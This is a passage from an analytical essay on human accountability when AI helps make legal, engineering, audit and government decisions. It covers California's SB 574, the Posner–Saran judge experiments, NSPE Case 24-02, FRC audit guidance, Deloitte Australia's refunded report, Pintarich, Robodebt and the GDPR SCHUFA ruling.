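California's governor approved SB 574 on 30 September 2026. The bill, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. Arbitrators also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the case file unless they first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment. The bill also forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year.

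The law firm Reed Smith (2026) wrote that an earlier draft would stop California-based cases from using the AI arbitrator. The final wording leaves some room for argument, because the AAA can say that its AI only drafts and that the human arbitrator makes the decision. But the AI also weighs the evidence and recommends who should win, which is hard to separate from deciding. Under the English approach in *Mazur*, it would matter whether a responsible person directed the work. California's test is stricter, because an arbitrator who supervises the AI closely and takes full responsibility for the award may still have delegated part of the decision.

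The new section sets no penalty for arbitrators. Its main effect would probably be to let losing parties argue that an arbitrator who broke the ban exceeded her powers. But the ban may not survive. Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical ban risks conflict with federal law, since the US Supreme Court doesn't let states interfere with the basic features of arbitration. It would be odd if the roofer and the builder could choose almost anyone as their arbitrator, but not someone working from an AI draft that they both asked for.

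Voluntary guidelines rely more on disclosure. Under the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's guidelines, which Cleary Gottlieb quotes, arbitrators should disclose any AI output from outside the record that influences their understanding of the case. A rule like this would have dealt with LaPaglia's most serious complaint without banning the use of AI.

### Language models and federal judges on the same cases

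To study how well AI decides cases, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave language models cases that US federal judges had decided in earlier experiments.

The first study, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), used a simulated appeal against a war crimes conviction. The appeal was based on a real case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent (earlier rulings on the same point) or departed from it, which made four versions of the case. A judge who simply applied the law would respond to the precedent and ignore how sympathetic the defendant was.

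The second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, concerned a passenger hurt in a car accident while a friend was driving him. Lawtee's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the variations. The judges had to choose which state's law governed the claim. Some states decide this by a rule, such as applying the law of the place where the accident happened, while others use a standard, such as applying the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute.

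| | *Judge AI* | *Silicon Formalism* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Human judges | 31 | 61 |
| What varied | Sympathy for the defendant; precedent | Rule or standard; sympathy for the parties; place of the accident |
| Human judges' decisions | Followed sympathy, not precedent | Inconsistent, with some errors |
| Model's decisions | Followed precedent, not sympathy | Correct every time |

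Law students had also taken part in the war crimes experiment, and GPT-4o decided much as they did. Tech.co's *Study* reports that the students followed precedent about 85% of the time and the model over 90%. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by rewriting their prompts, but failed. In the accident case, the judges followed the law somewhat more often when it was a rule than when it was a standard, but the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5 made no errors under either.

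These results are striking, but the 31 judges were split across four versions, which left only about eight per version. They were also deciding imaginary cases with nothing at stake. The model may have had an unfair advantage, because the original experiments had been published and its training data could have included descriptions of the cases. Giving the right answer to one accident case a hundred times also doesn't show that the model would get a hundred different cases right.

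### Is strict rule-following a merit?

A formalist judge applies the rules without regard to sympathy. Legal realists, the opposing school, believe that judges also respond to fairness and circumstances, whatever they write in their opinions. Posner and Saran's models produced formalist rulings.

Kieffaber (2025) argues that textualists, who want judges to stick to the words of a statute, should welcome AI judges. Posner is less sure. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students, like AI, are rigid formalists and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. This argument is weak. Law students also lack experience, so not wanting them as judges doesn't show that keeping to precedent is one of their faults.

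Whether strict rule-following is a merit depends on how much the law leaves open. Suppose a roofing contract gives the builder 14 days to report a defect to the roofer, and he reports a leak on day 16 because he was in hospital. Strict rule-following is a merit here because both parties agreed to the deadline and could plan around it. An arbitrator who excuses the builder out of sympathy takes away a protection that the contract gave the roofer.

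If the contract instead requires notice "within a reasonable time", the hospital stay is legally relevant, and an arbitrator who ignores it has misapplied the contract. This is weak discretion in Dworkin's sense, and competent arbitrators could disagree about day 16. The experiments provide little evidence about such cases. In the war crimes appeal, sympathy was meant to be irrelevant to the result, so the model was right to ignore it. That result doesn't show whether the model would notice a human circumstance that it was legally required to weigh.

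The 100% score is also less impressive for the standard than for the rule. Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be exercising the discretion it allows. If so, GPT-5's perfect score means that it always picked the answer the researchers had marked as correct, where the law arguably allowed more than one.

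Consistency also has a drawback. If every arbitrator starts from a draft by the same AI, the same misreading of "reasonable time" could appear in every award, and nobody could cite a conflicting decision. When only one judge misreads the phrase, other judges will probably disagree, and an appeal court can settle the matter.

Some judges use language models more narrowly, as evidence of what ordinary words mean. One federal appeal judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the hope that this makes judging more objective. Their objection is reasonable, because someone still has to choose the model, word the question and decide how much weight to give the answer, and a judge can make these choices without noticing.

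### Can a machine judge at all?

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith would say that GPT-5 didn't judge anything in these experiments. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes judgement from reckoning, the calculation and pattern-matching at which machines can be far better than people. Someone who judges must also know that her descriptions refer to a real world, care whether they are true of it, and take responsibility for getting it right.

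On this view, an AI that reads the roofer's file is only processing words about a roof, whereas a good arbitrator knows that they refer to a real roof with people living under it. If the photographs show slate and the contract specifies tiles, she will suspect that someone has uploaded pictures of the wrong house. A system without that concern for the facts might write a well-reasoned award that treats the photographs and the contract as describing the same house.

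Eugene Volokh, a law professor, thinks an AI judge should be evaluated by the opinions it writes, regardless of how it produces them. He proposes having experts read opinions by an AI and by human judges without knowing which are which. If they found the AI's opinions at least as persuasive as an average judge's, society should be willing to use it. He prefers persuasiveness to correctness because lawyers disagree about the correct answer in hard cases, and a good opinion is one that convinces informed readers. He suggests trying the AI first in arbitration, because the parties can consent.

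Volokh's test has the great advantage of being practical to run. A test for Smith's kind of judgement would be much harder to devise, and some human judges might fail it. But persuasiveness is a risky measure for language models because they are very good at writing plausible text. In *Cork v Smith*, an experienced partner believed an invented rule. To avoid grading only style, a panel would have to look up every authority and read the evidence as well as the opinion.

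An AI judge might also be too easily persuaded by the parties. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies this by having one model write arguments for each side and another decide how a US, English or Irish court should rule. If better advocacy could change the result on the same facts and law, the richer party could gain an advantage that a panel reading one opinion at a time wouldn't see.

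Posner also raises the difficulty that a model can produce good legal arguments, but it isn't clear that these led to its decision. Volokh can fairly reply that the same is true of people, and Posner himself speaks of a gap between how judges reach decisions and how they justify them. That reply helps to defend a single opinion, but it works less well for the next case, because reasons that played no part in a decision are a poor guide to what the system will do when the facts change.

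Volokh seems to be right about a dispute over a $30,000 roof. The range of such disputes is narrow, the experts have past awards for comparison, and either party can refuse. Smith's objection becomes stronger as cases get less like the training data, because a blind test on ordinary disputes can't show whether a system would recognise an extraordinary one.

### The losing party's claim to a human judge

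Even an AI that passed Volokh's test might leave the losing party with a legitimate complaint. A judgment takes away someone's money, home or liberty, and the loser can reasonably demand that whoever makes it be able to explain the decision and face consequences for abusing the power. Software can't face consequences, and the explanations it gives may not be the real reasons for its decision. On this argument, the loser is entitled to a decision by an accountable person, even if a machine would have decided better.

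Posner ends up close to this view. If a case is evenly balanced, he says, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

One objection is that legal systems don't always honour this claim. Juries give no reasons, and nobody punishes them for a bad verdict. Arbitrators are hardly more at risk of punishment, since the American Arbitration Association's rules exclude their liability, as Akin Gump notes. An accurate machine may also be better for the losing party than an accountable judge who takes three years to decide.

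Still, jurors listen to the evidence together and have to live with what they decide, and the trial judge can often intervene. In arbitration, the builder can consent to give up his claim to a human decision in return for a quick and cheap one, provided he knows what he is giving up and hasn't just accepted an unnoticed clause in a standard contract. Consumers and employees could easily accept such a clause unknowingly if the AAA extends the tool to them, as it eventually hopes to do. A defendant in court hasn't agreed to give up a human decision, so his claim to one is much stronger.

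If the losing party is entitled to an accountable decision, the person who signs it must have considered the case closely enough to defend the result in their own words. A signature is not enough if the arbitrator can only say that the draft looked fine.

### What the EU and English rules permit

The EU's AI Act doesn't ban AI from courts, but it classes a system as high-risk if a judicial authority uses it to help research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. As Akin Gump points out, the category includes similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, so it could cover an AI arbitrator in Europe. Once the high-risk duties take effect, the developer will have to manage risks, test for accuracy and use suitable data, and the user will have to arrange human oversight and keep logs. A recital, which explains the Act's purpose but isn't binding by itself, states that AI may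 support a judge's decision but must not replace it.

England has no comparable statute. The October 2025 version of the judiciary's guidance lets judges use AI but holds them personally responsible for what they issue in their name. It treats summarising text and administrative work as suitable uses, and advises against relying on AI for legal analysis or for research the judge can't verify. Judges generally don't have to tell the parties about their preparatory work, so a litigant may never learn that the judge used AI.

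American judges differ on whether their staff may use AI. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports a survey of federal judges in which one in three permit or encourage their staff to use it, while 20% formally prohibit it.

Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports that Lord Justice Birss, who gave the main judgment in *Mazur*, uploads a judgment to the judiciary's secure chatbot only after he has finished writing it, and asks for inconsistencies. The chatbot isn't always right, but it often finds something he can make clearer. He called it "obviously ridiculous" for a judge to blame AI for a made-up case. With the AI arbitrator, the machine writes first and a person checks, so an arbitrator who skips the check signs the machine's reasoning. Birss avoids this risk because he reasons out the judgment himself before using the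 chatbot.

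## Auditors and engineers who sign for work done with AI

Engineers and auditors sign for the benefit of people who can't check the work. A town relies on the engineer's seal on its water supply plans, and an investor relies on the auditor's opinion of a company's accounts. Junior staff have long done much of the work behind both signatures, so both professions already had rules on how closely the person who signs must be involved. Those rules now also apply to work done with AI.

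### What the two signatures certify

In the United States, a licensed engineer may seal only work that she did herself or that others did under her direction and control. The profession calls this "responsible charge". *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics board opinion from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, includes the society's definition of the term. The engineer must be actively engaged from conception to completion, and must make the engineering decisions herself or supervise and control the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings isn't enough if she took no part in developing them. English solicitors have more freedom, since they can supervise some routine litigation by checking samples of the work.

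A company prepares its own accounts, and an auditor gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, which means error or fraud large enough to matter to the people who rely on them. Her opinion offers reasonable assurance, not certainty, so a careful auditor can approve accounts that later turn out to be wrong. Her signature certifies that she gathered enough good evidence and judged it with professional scepticism, the habit of questioning what managers say and looking for evidence against it. Her mistake may be a failure to ask a question, which is harder to see than an engineer's mistake because the latter is usually visible somewhere in the drawings.

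### Case 24-02

In the NSPE board's Case 24-02, a client hires Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, to write a report on a newly recognised groundwater contaminant and to design changes to a site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A knows the subject but is less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts has retired. Engineer A uses AI for both jobs, including drafting software that is new to the market and unfamiliar to the engineer.

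For the report, Engineer A gives the AI the client's information and asks for a first draft. The engineer then checks key facts against journal articles, searches for the phrasing online in case the AI copied it, and changes some of the wording. The engineer gives the AI-generated plans only a cursory review and makes some adjustments to suit the site. Engineer A doesn't mention the AI to the client, who finds the report satisfactory but thinks it reads as if two people wrote it. The plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

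The board found the report partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject and had checked the draft about as carefully as one would check an intern's work. But the engineer had entered the client's private information without permission, and the report lacked the necessary technical citations. The board did not object to AI-assisted drafting of the plans in itself, but it found that Engineer A acted unethically by sealing them without keeping responsible charge. The board expects an engineer to set guidelines and constraints for the AI, challenge its recommendations and understand the result before accepting it.

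It is odd that reviewing a finished draft counted as responsible charge for the report when reviewing finished drawings did not for the plans. The best explanation is probably that the AI mostly supplied prose for the report. Engineer A had observed the site for over a year and seems to have written the analysis of the groundwater data personally. In the plans, the dimensions and safety features were engineering decisions, and no engineer had made them.

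On a strict reading, even a perfect final check of an AI-generated design is not enough. This standard is demanding, but it makes practical sense because an engineer who has written down what the design must contain is more likely to notice a missing safety feature than one who starts from a tidy set of plans.

The board was less convincing on two other points. It equated using an "open-source" AI tool with making the client's information public, but a model that runs on the engineer's own computer needn't send the information anywhere. It also reasoned that the AI had contributed enough to warrant disclosure, then concluded that Engineer A had no duty to disclose its contribution unless the contract required it.

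The state boards that license engineers can take their own view of AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI software as a tool in its *PAO 71 Response*, and notes that neither the state's practice acts nor the board's rules directly ban such software.

### Choosing which ledger entries to investigate

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has published detailed examples of how auditors might use AI. In *AI in audit* (2025), a fictional firm audits a listed retailer and must check the retailer's journals (entries in its ledger) for fraud. A manager can inflate profits with a few false journals among thousands of genuine ones.

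Auditors traditionally filter journals using fixed rules based on details such as size or posting time. The firm's AI tool looks for journals that are unusual compared with the rest. It can find subtler patterns, but if someone consistently posts to an odd account, those entries may look normal. The firm therefore combines the AI with fixed rules and gives each journal a single risk score.

| Stage | What the software may do | What people must decide | What they record |
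|---|---|---|---|
| Building the tool | Work out what is normal for a company | Which model to use, how to weight each test and which scores count as high risk | How the firm chose and tested the model, and when teams may use it |
| Preparing the audit | Block outdated versions of the tool | Whether the ledger data are complete and accurate, and whether the tool suits this audit | The tool's purpose, version and settings, and why it is suitable |
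| Selecting journals | Score every journal and show which features made it unusual | Whether the selection makes sense for this company | How the team used the results |
| Following up | – | What further evidence to get and whether any journal is fraudulent | The evidence and the reasons for the conclusion |

The firm keeps most records of the tool's development centrally and the rest on the file for the particular audit. The FRC's guidance isn't prescriptive, and the binding requirements are in the auditing standards.

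In the example, the tool flags some journals because their amounts are uncommon for that description and time of posting. The team finds that the amounts are correct. To use invented figures, suppose that most evening journals marked "rent" are for £500 and a few are for £20,000. If £20,000 is the real rent, the flagged journals are fine, and the £500 journals that the tool treated as normal need explaining. The team also investigates those and finds genuine transactions with the wrong description. It then has to decide whether the problem extends further, and record why it thinks not. An auditor who checked only the flagged journals would have missed the wrongly described transactions.

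### Agents in the audit

In March 2026, the FRC published what it called the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). Because nobody instructs an agent at each step, the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) proposes "control points", where an auditor reviews an intermediate result or authorises the next action. Firms decide where to put them. They have to plan for dangers such as an agent drifting from its goal during a long task because it repeatedly compresses the original instructions to save space.

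The FRC gives two examples that involve very different amounts of review. In the first, a language model summarises a company's board minutes, but the auditor still has to read the minutes herself. In the second, a partly agentic tool scores sales contracts for the risk that the company has recorded the revenue wrongly, and auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold. Nobody checks each contract's score, but the auditor considers whether the selection fits what she knows about the company, and the tool refers low-confidence judgements to her.

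The FRC allows lighter review because an imperfect tool can still make the whole audit more reliable. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 contracts are misstated and the auditors have time to test 50. A random sample would include one misstated contract on average. If the tool picks 50 that include half of the misstated ones, the auditors find ten, even though the other 40 are false alarms. Auditors already target risky contracts, so the real gain would be smaller. The ten that the tool missed may also share a feature it doesn't check for, in which case it could miss them again next year.

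KPMG has tried giving agents a much larger role. It used more than 100 of them to audit an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized UK companies, according to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026). The agents gathered and analysed data, suggested next steps and drafted conclusions. Staff set the agents' objectives, checked their work periodically and challenged their conclusions, and a partner signed off the experimental audit. KPMG's accountants carried out a conventional audit at the same time, and the firm based its official opinion only on that audit.

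KPMG's UK head of audit, Cath Burnet, said the AI sometimes produced better questions than the regular team. A person had to step in when an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. This is KPMG's own description of one audit, and the company's accounts may have contained nothing serious to find. A better test would be to plant known errors in a set of accounts and count how many each team caught.

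*FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) reports on guidance that the FRC issued in November. The FRC warned that sharing an AI's findings with clients can threaten auditors' independence, though it didn't ban AI. An auditor who uses such findings to advise a company on its stock control, for example, may later have to judge the results of her own advice.

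### Do firms know whether AI improves their audits?

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) reports that none of the six largest UK audit firms had a formal way to measure how automated tools affected audit quality. The firms mainly counted how many teams used the most common tools, and typically did so to manage software licences. They generally had no performance indicators for the tools, although one firm compared usage with targets. A usage target could do harm if it led teams to use a tool on audits it didn't suit.

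The review covered all kinds of automated tools and relied on answers from the second quarter of 2024, when the firms used generative AI mostly for chatbots and similar aids. All six firms tested tools before release, and some may have since begun measuring the tools' effects. But a tool that works in testing can still make an audit worse if staff trust it too much or stop looking elsewhere.

### Deloitte Australia's refunded report

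In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers and give independent advice on whether it worked as intended. Deloitte issued a statement of assurance, although the review wasn't an audit of accounts. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025).

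The final report came out in July 2025. It attributed two nonexistent books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, and Fortune (2025) reports that it contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors and alerted the media. According to Accounting Times, he had found more than a dozen fabrications attributed to his colleagues. Letters released by DEWR show that the department contacted Deloitte on 22 August, after a journalist's query.

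DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte later told the Department of Finance that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR complained that Deloitte had apologised for the mistakes without telling it that AI was the cause. It demanded repayment of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the price, and Deloitte agreed.

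Deloitte issued a corrected report in September and maintained that the errors didn't affect its findings. That may be true, since the main work was on a computer system, but its own chief risk officer directed the review on which it based this claim. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that staff hadn't followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

A list of references is one of the easiest things to verify. A junior employee could have searched for each title, but an outsider who knew the field found the errors. In Case 24-02, too, the client found the mistakes after the engineer had sealed the plans. These cases show that a respected name on a document isn't evidence that anyone checked it. They don't show how often signatories miss errors, because nobody hears about the ones they catch in time.

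### When the signatory takes the blame for the system

A signatory with little control over the AI may end up taking the blame for its mistakes. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The Observer applies this idea to the safety driver in a self-driving Uber car.

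Engineer A doesn't fit this description, because the engineer chose the tools and could have checked the plans properly. An audit partner might fit it. In the FRC's journal example, the firm requires its tool on most audits with good enough data, so a partner can't easily refuse to use it. If the tool depends on another company's language model, even the firm may be unable to examine the training data. The FRC accepts this and expects firms to consider more testing or review to compensate. If the tool misses a fraud and the partner had only two days to review its work, it would be unfair to blame her alone.

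One reply is that liability improves the work before anyone signs. An engineer who could lose her licence has a strong reason to demand software whose results she can check, and to refuse to seal a design she can't verify. Companies that want her business then have to build such software.

KPMG's pilot is consistent with this reply. Its system logs which parts of a document each agent used, down to the character, and the firm didn't rely on the agents for its official opinion. Audit firms also risk large fines. City AM's *AI-enhanced deception* reports that the FRC fined the four largest firms more than £154 million over five years, before discounts.

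But liability encourages checking only if the signatory expects to pay for skipping it. Let $k$ be the cost of a check, $e$ the chance of a serious error, $d$ the chance that someone later discovers it and $L$ the signatory's loss if they do. If the check would catch the error, self-interest favours it only when

$$k < e \, d \, L$$

Suppose a check costs the signatory £500, the AI makes a serious error in 5% of cases, and each error has a 20% chance of being discovered, in which case she loses £100,000. Skipping the check would cost her £1,000 on average, so she checks. If the error rate falls to 1%, skipping costs her only £200, and she has a financial reason to stop checking. But if each error costs other people £1 million, the check is still worth £10,000 on average to them. Better AI can therefore weaken the incentive to check while checking is still well worth the money. Professional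 pride and random inspections by the regulator, which raise the chance of discovery, may make up some of the difference.

The reply also assumes that the signatory can refuse. Junior staff often can't, and a partner may not want to tell her firm that its expensive new system is unusable. RPC's *The risks and rewards of AI* explains that under UK audit rules, the firm and the partner in charge both keep full responsibility for the quality of the audit. This matters because a firm that can be fined has a reason to choose its tools carefully and give partners enough time to review the results.

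The company that made the underlying model is harder to hold responsible. In City AM's *AI will not replace auditors’ judgment, says regulator chief*, the FRC's chief executive, Richard Moriarty, says the regulator's role is to regulate the people accountable for algorithms, not the algorithms themselves. An audit firm could try to recover its losses from the company, but only if the firm had negotiated a contract that allows this.

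## Automated decisions by public authorities and health insurers

A public official answers for a decision because a statute gave her, or the minister she works for, the power to make it, whereas an auditor answers for her opinion because she signed it. If the statute calls for a person to weigh each case, a decision by software can be unlawful even when the result is right. Health insurers, though not public authorities, also decide whether people get something they may urgently need, and some US laws now limit which of those decisions a machine may make.

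### Who has to decide

Suppose a statute lets a minister pay a grant to any disabled person who reasonably needs an adapted car. Two rules of English public law limit how the minister may use that power, and other common-law countries have similar rules.

Under the rule against fettering, an official who has a discretion must exercise it. She may adopt a policy, but she must still consider cases that don't fit it. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, a ministry with discretion to subsidise industrial equipment had decided to pay nothing for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the ministry's refusal to subsidise them. A ministry with many applications may follow a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, if it will listen to anyone who has something new to say.

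Software makes this listening difficult. A program that rejects every item under £25 applies the policy perfectly without taking the argument about the cylinders into account. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal statutes, warns of this risk in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) and advises departments to seek legal advice before automating any decision that involves discretion or evaluation, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made reasonable efforts.

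The second rule is that an official may delegate a power only as the law allows. The main relaxation of this rule is the Carltona principle, named after a food company whose factory the British government requisitioned during the Second World War. The company objected that a civil servant had made the decision and the minister hadn't considered it himself. The Court of Appeal ruled in 1943 that ministers have far too many functions to perform in person, so Parliament must expect their officials to act for them. The official's decision counts as the minister's, and the minister answers to Parliament for it. The principle doesn't cover some grave decisions. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because the Secretary of State hadn't personally considered the order that detained him.

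Carltona probably doesn't cover software. The practical reason for the principle applies, since a benefits agency handles more claims than its staff can read. But the court had in mind responsible officials who could understand the statute and whom a minister could hold to account. Parliament doesn't seem to have relied on the principle for machines. The Social Security Act 1998 expressly lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells departments that they need express legislative authority before a system makes a decision under a statute, and that the statute must name someone with ultimate responsibility, usually the minister or agency head.

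Naming a responsible person establishes who is accountable for the decision, much as *Mazur* did for solicitors, but it doesn't ensure that anyone considered the applicant's case.

### Germany's ban on automating discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated official decision only if a legal provision permits the automation and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). Discretion means a choice about what to do once the facts satisfy the law, such as whether to fine a trader or only warn him. A margin of assessment is the authority's freedom to judge whether the facts satisfy a vague standard, with only limited checks by the courts. Grading an exam is a typical example.

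The section therefore excludes even what Dworkin called weak discretion. This is stricter than necessary for simple standards, where an authority could test the software's answers. But it applies before anyone suffers harm, and an authority can usually tell from the statute whether it has discretion.

The ban covers only fully automated decisions, so a decision may fall outside it if an official signs whatever the software proposes. The Act also doesn't govern tax or most social benefits, which have their own procedural codes. Those codes allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, and they leave much of the screening for such cases to the authority's own filters.

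Section 35a looks stable for now. In May 2026, the interior committee of the German parliament recommended amendments to the Act, mostly on electronic communication. Its report, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), proposes no change to section 35a. But the states have their own procedure acts, and a bill in the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's parliament, would permit fully automated decisions without excluding those that involve discretion. Bavarian authorities would still have a general duty to exercise any discretion they had, so a court could set aside a decision made without regard to it, but only if the affected person challenged the decision. In Austria, by contrast, explanatory notes to a draft law, available from the Austrian Parliament, state that a human being must approve an authority's decisions under present law.

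### A tax letter that nobody read

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raised the more basic issue of whether an authority has made a decision at all if no official thought about it.

Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, agreed with Pintarich that he would pay the tax while the office considered whether to cancel the interest. Celantano then entered some details into a computer template, which produced a letter in the name of the Deputy Commissioner. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 and described this "payout figure" as including interest. Celantano hadn't read the letter. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told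 him that he still owed most of the interest.

All three judges thought that the letter, read naturally, was a promise to settle the whole debt. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington still ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both reaching a conclusion through a mental process and expressing that conclusion outwardly. Celantano believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to cancel so much interest, and he hadn't considered the request. Because he had reached no conclusion, there was no decision, despite the letter. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair but thought that such a mix-up would rarely happen.

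Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the letter came from the agency's normal practices and whether it would look like a decision to the outside world. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He thought an agency shouldn't be able to disown such a letter by pointing to its officer's private thoughts. Kerr also argued that the legal idea of a decision has to change with technology, because agencies already use automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and he doubted that cases like this would stay rare.

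The majority's test protected the agency from its own software, to the detriment of a taxpayer who had done exactly what the letter asked, even though requiring human thought might seem to protect people from machines. The test could also harm someone who receives an automated refusal, because if the refusal isn't a decision, it is unclear what she can challenge in court. Kerr's approach is better for both people because it holds the agency to what it sends out.

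The majority's view remains the law, however. According to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*, the High Court refused permission for a further appeal, and the tax office has endorsed the two-part test. The test may not apply to every automated system, since the majority accepted that it was general and might not fit every issue, and Parliament can override it. The Business Names Registration Act, which Kerr cited, already treats a program's decisions as the agency's own.

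### Robodebt

A much larger failure had already occurred in Australia. From 2015 to 2019, its welfare agency used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid. The scheme compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't explain the difference, the scheme spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

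Suppose a man earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses his job and claims benefit from January to June. He correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights and receives A$600 in each. The program divides A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and counts A$1,000 as his income in each one. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (an invented rule, but of a typical kind), the program calculates an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight and bills him for A$5,525 that he does not owe.

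A person looking at the file would probably have asked whether he had worked all year. The scheme instead left him to prove the average wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. It wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was unlawful.

Robodebt used no AI, and it didn't strictly fetter a discretion, because a person's income in a particular fortnight is a fact that the law required the agency to establish. A ban on automating discretion, like Germany's, would therefore not have covered the scheme. A more relevant provision of the German Act requires an authority that uses automated systems to take account of relevant facts that a person puts forward and that the automated procedure wouldn't have found. That would have helped people who replied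 to the agency's letters, but not people who never received them.

The commission's 57 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body that could audit automated systems for fairness and usability, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The government consulted on the framework in the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*, and iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that it has since told the Attorney-General to develop one. On 7 September 2026, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The government is unlikely to support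 it.

The Australian government has proposed automating more decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support. The Department of Health's summary, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), describes the automation as covering administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments. The bill's wording seems to go further. FeedBagel's news summary, *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*, quotes it as covering cases where there is "a discretion being exercised" or "an evaluative judgement being made". The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre in Sydney, objected in a Senate submission to automating such decisions and to what it called hidden limits on review.

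A government amendment to the bill requires the agency's chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Later changes, set out in the Australian Department of Health's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), require the agency to tell people that they have a debt and why, give participants 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the money.

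The rules on debts address a failing of Robodebt, because the person can correct the facts before the agency collects. They do much less to prevent the fettering of discretion. A woman who learns a week in advance how a program will assess her needs may still not get anyone to consider why she doesn't fit its categories.

### When is a decision "solely" automated?

European data protection law is based on the individual's rights rather than the official's powers, so it covers companies as well as authorities. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Under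 the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could try to avoid it by having someone click "approve". It was also unclear whether the rule covered systems that produce a score for someone else to use. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with the second problem in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had scored her. SCHUFA described its method only in outline and argued that the banks made the decisions.

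The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, people would lack protection, because the bank wouldn't know how the score was made and the agency, which did know, would have no duties to them under Article 22. The court left the German judges to decide whether a national law validly authorised the scoring.

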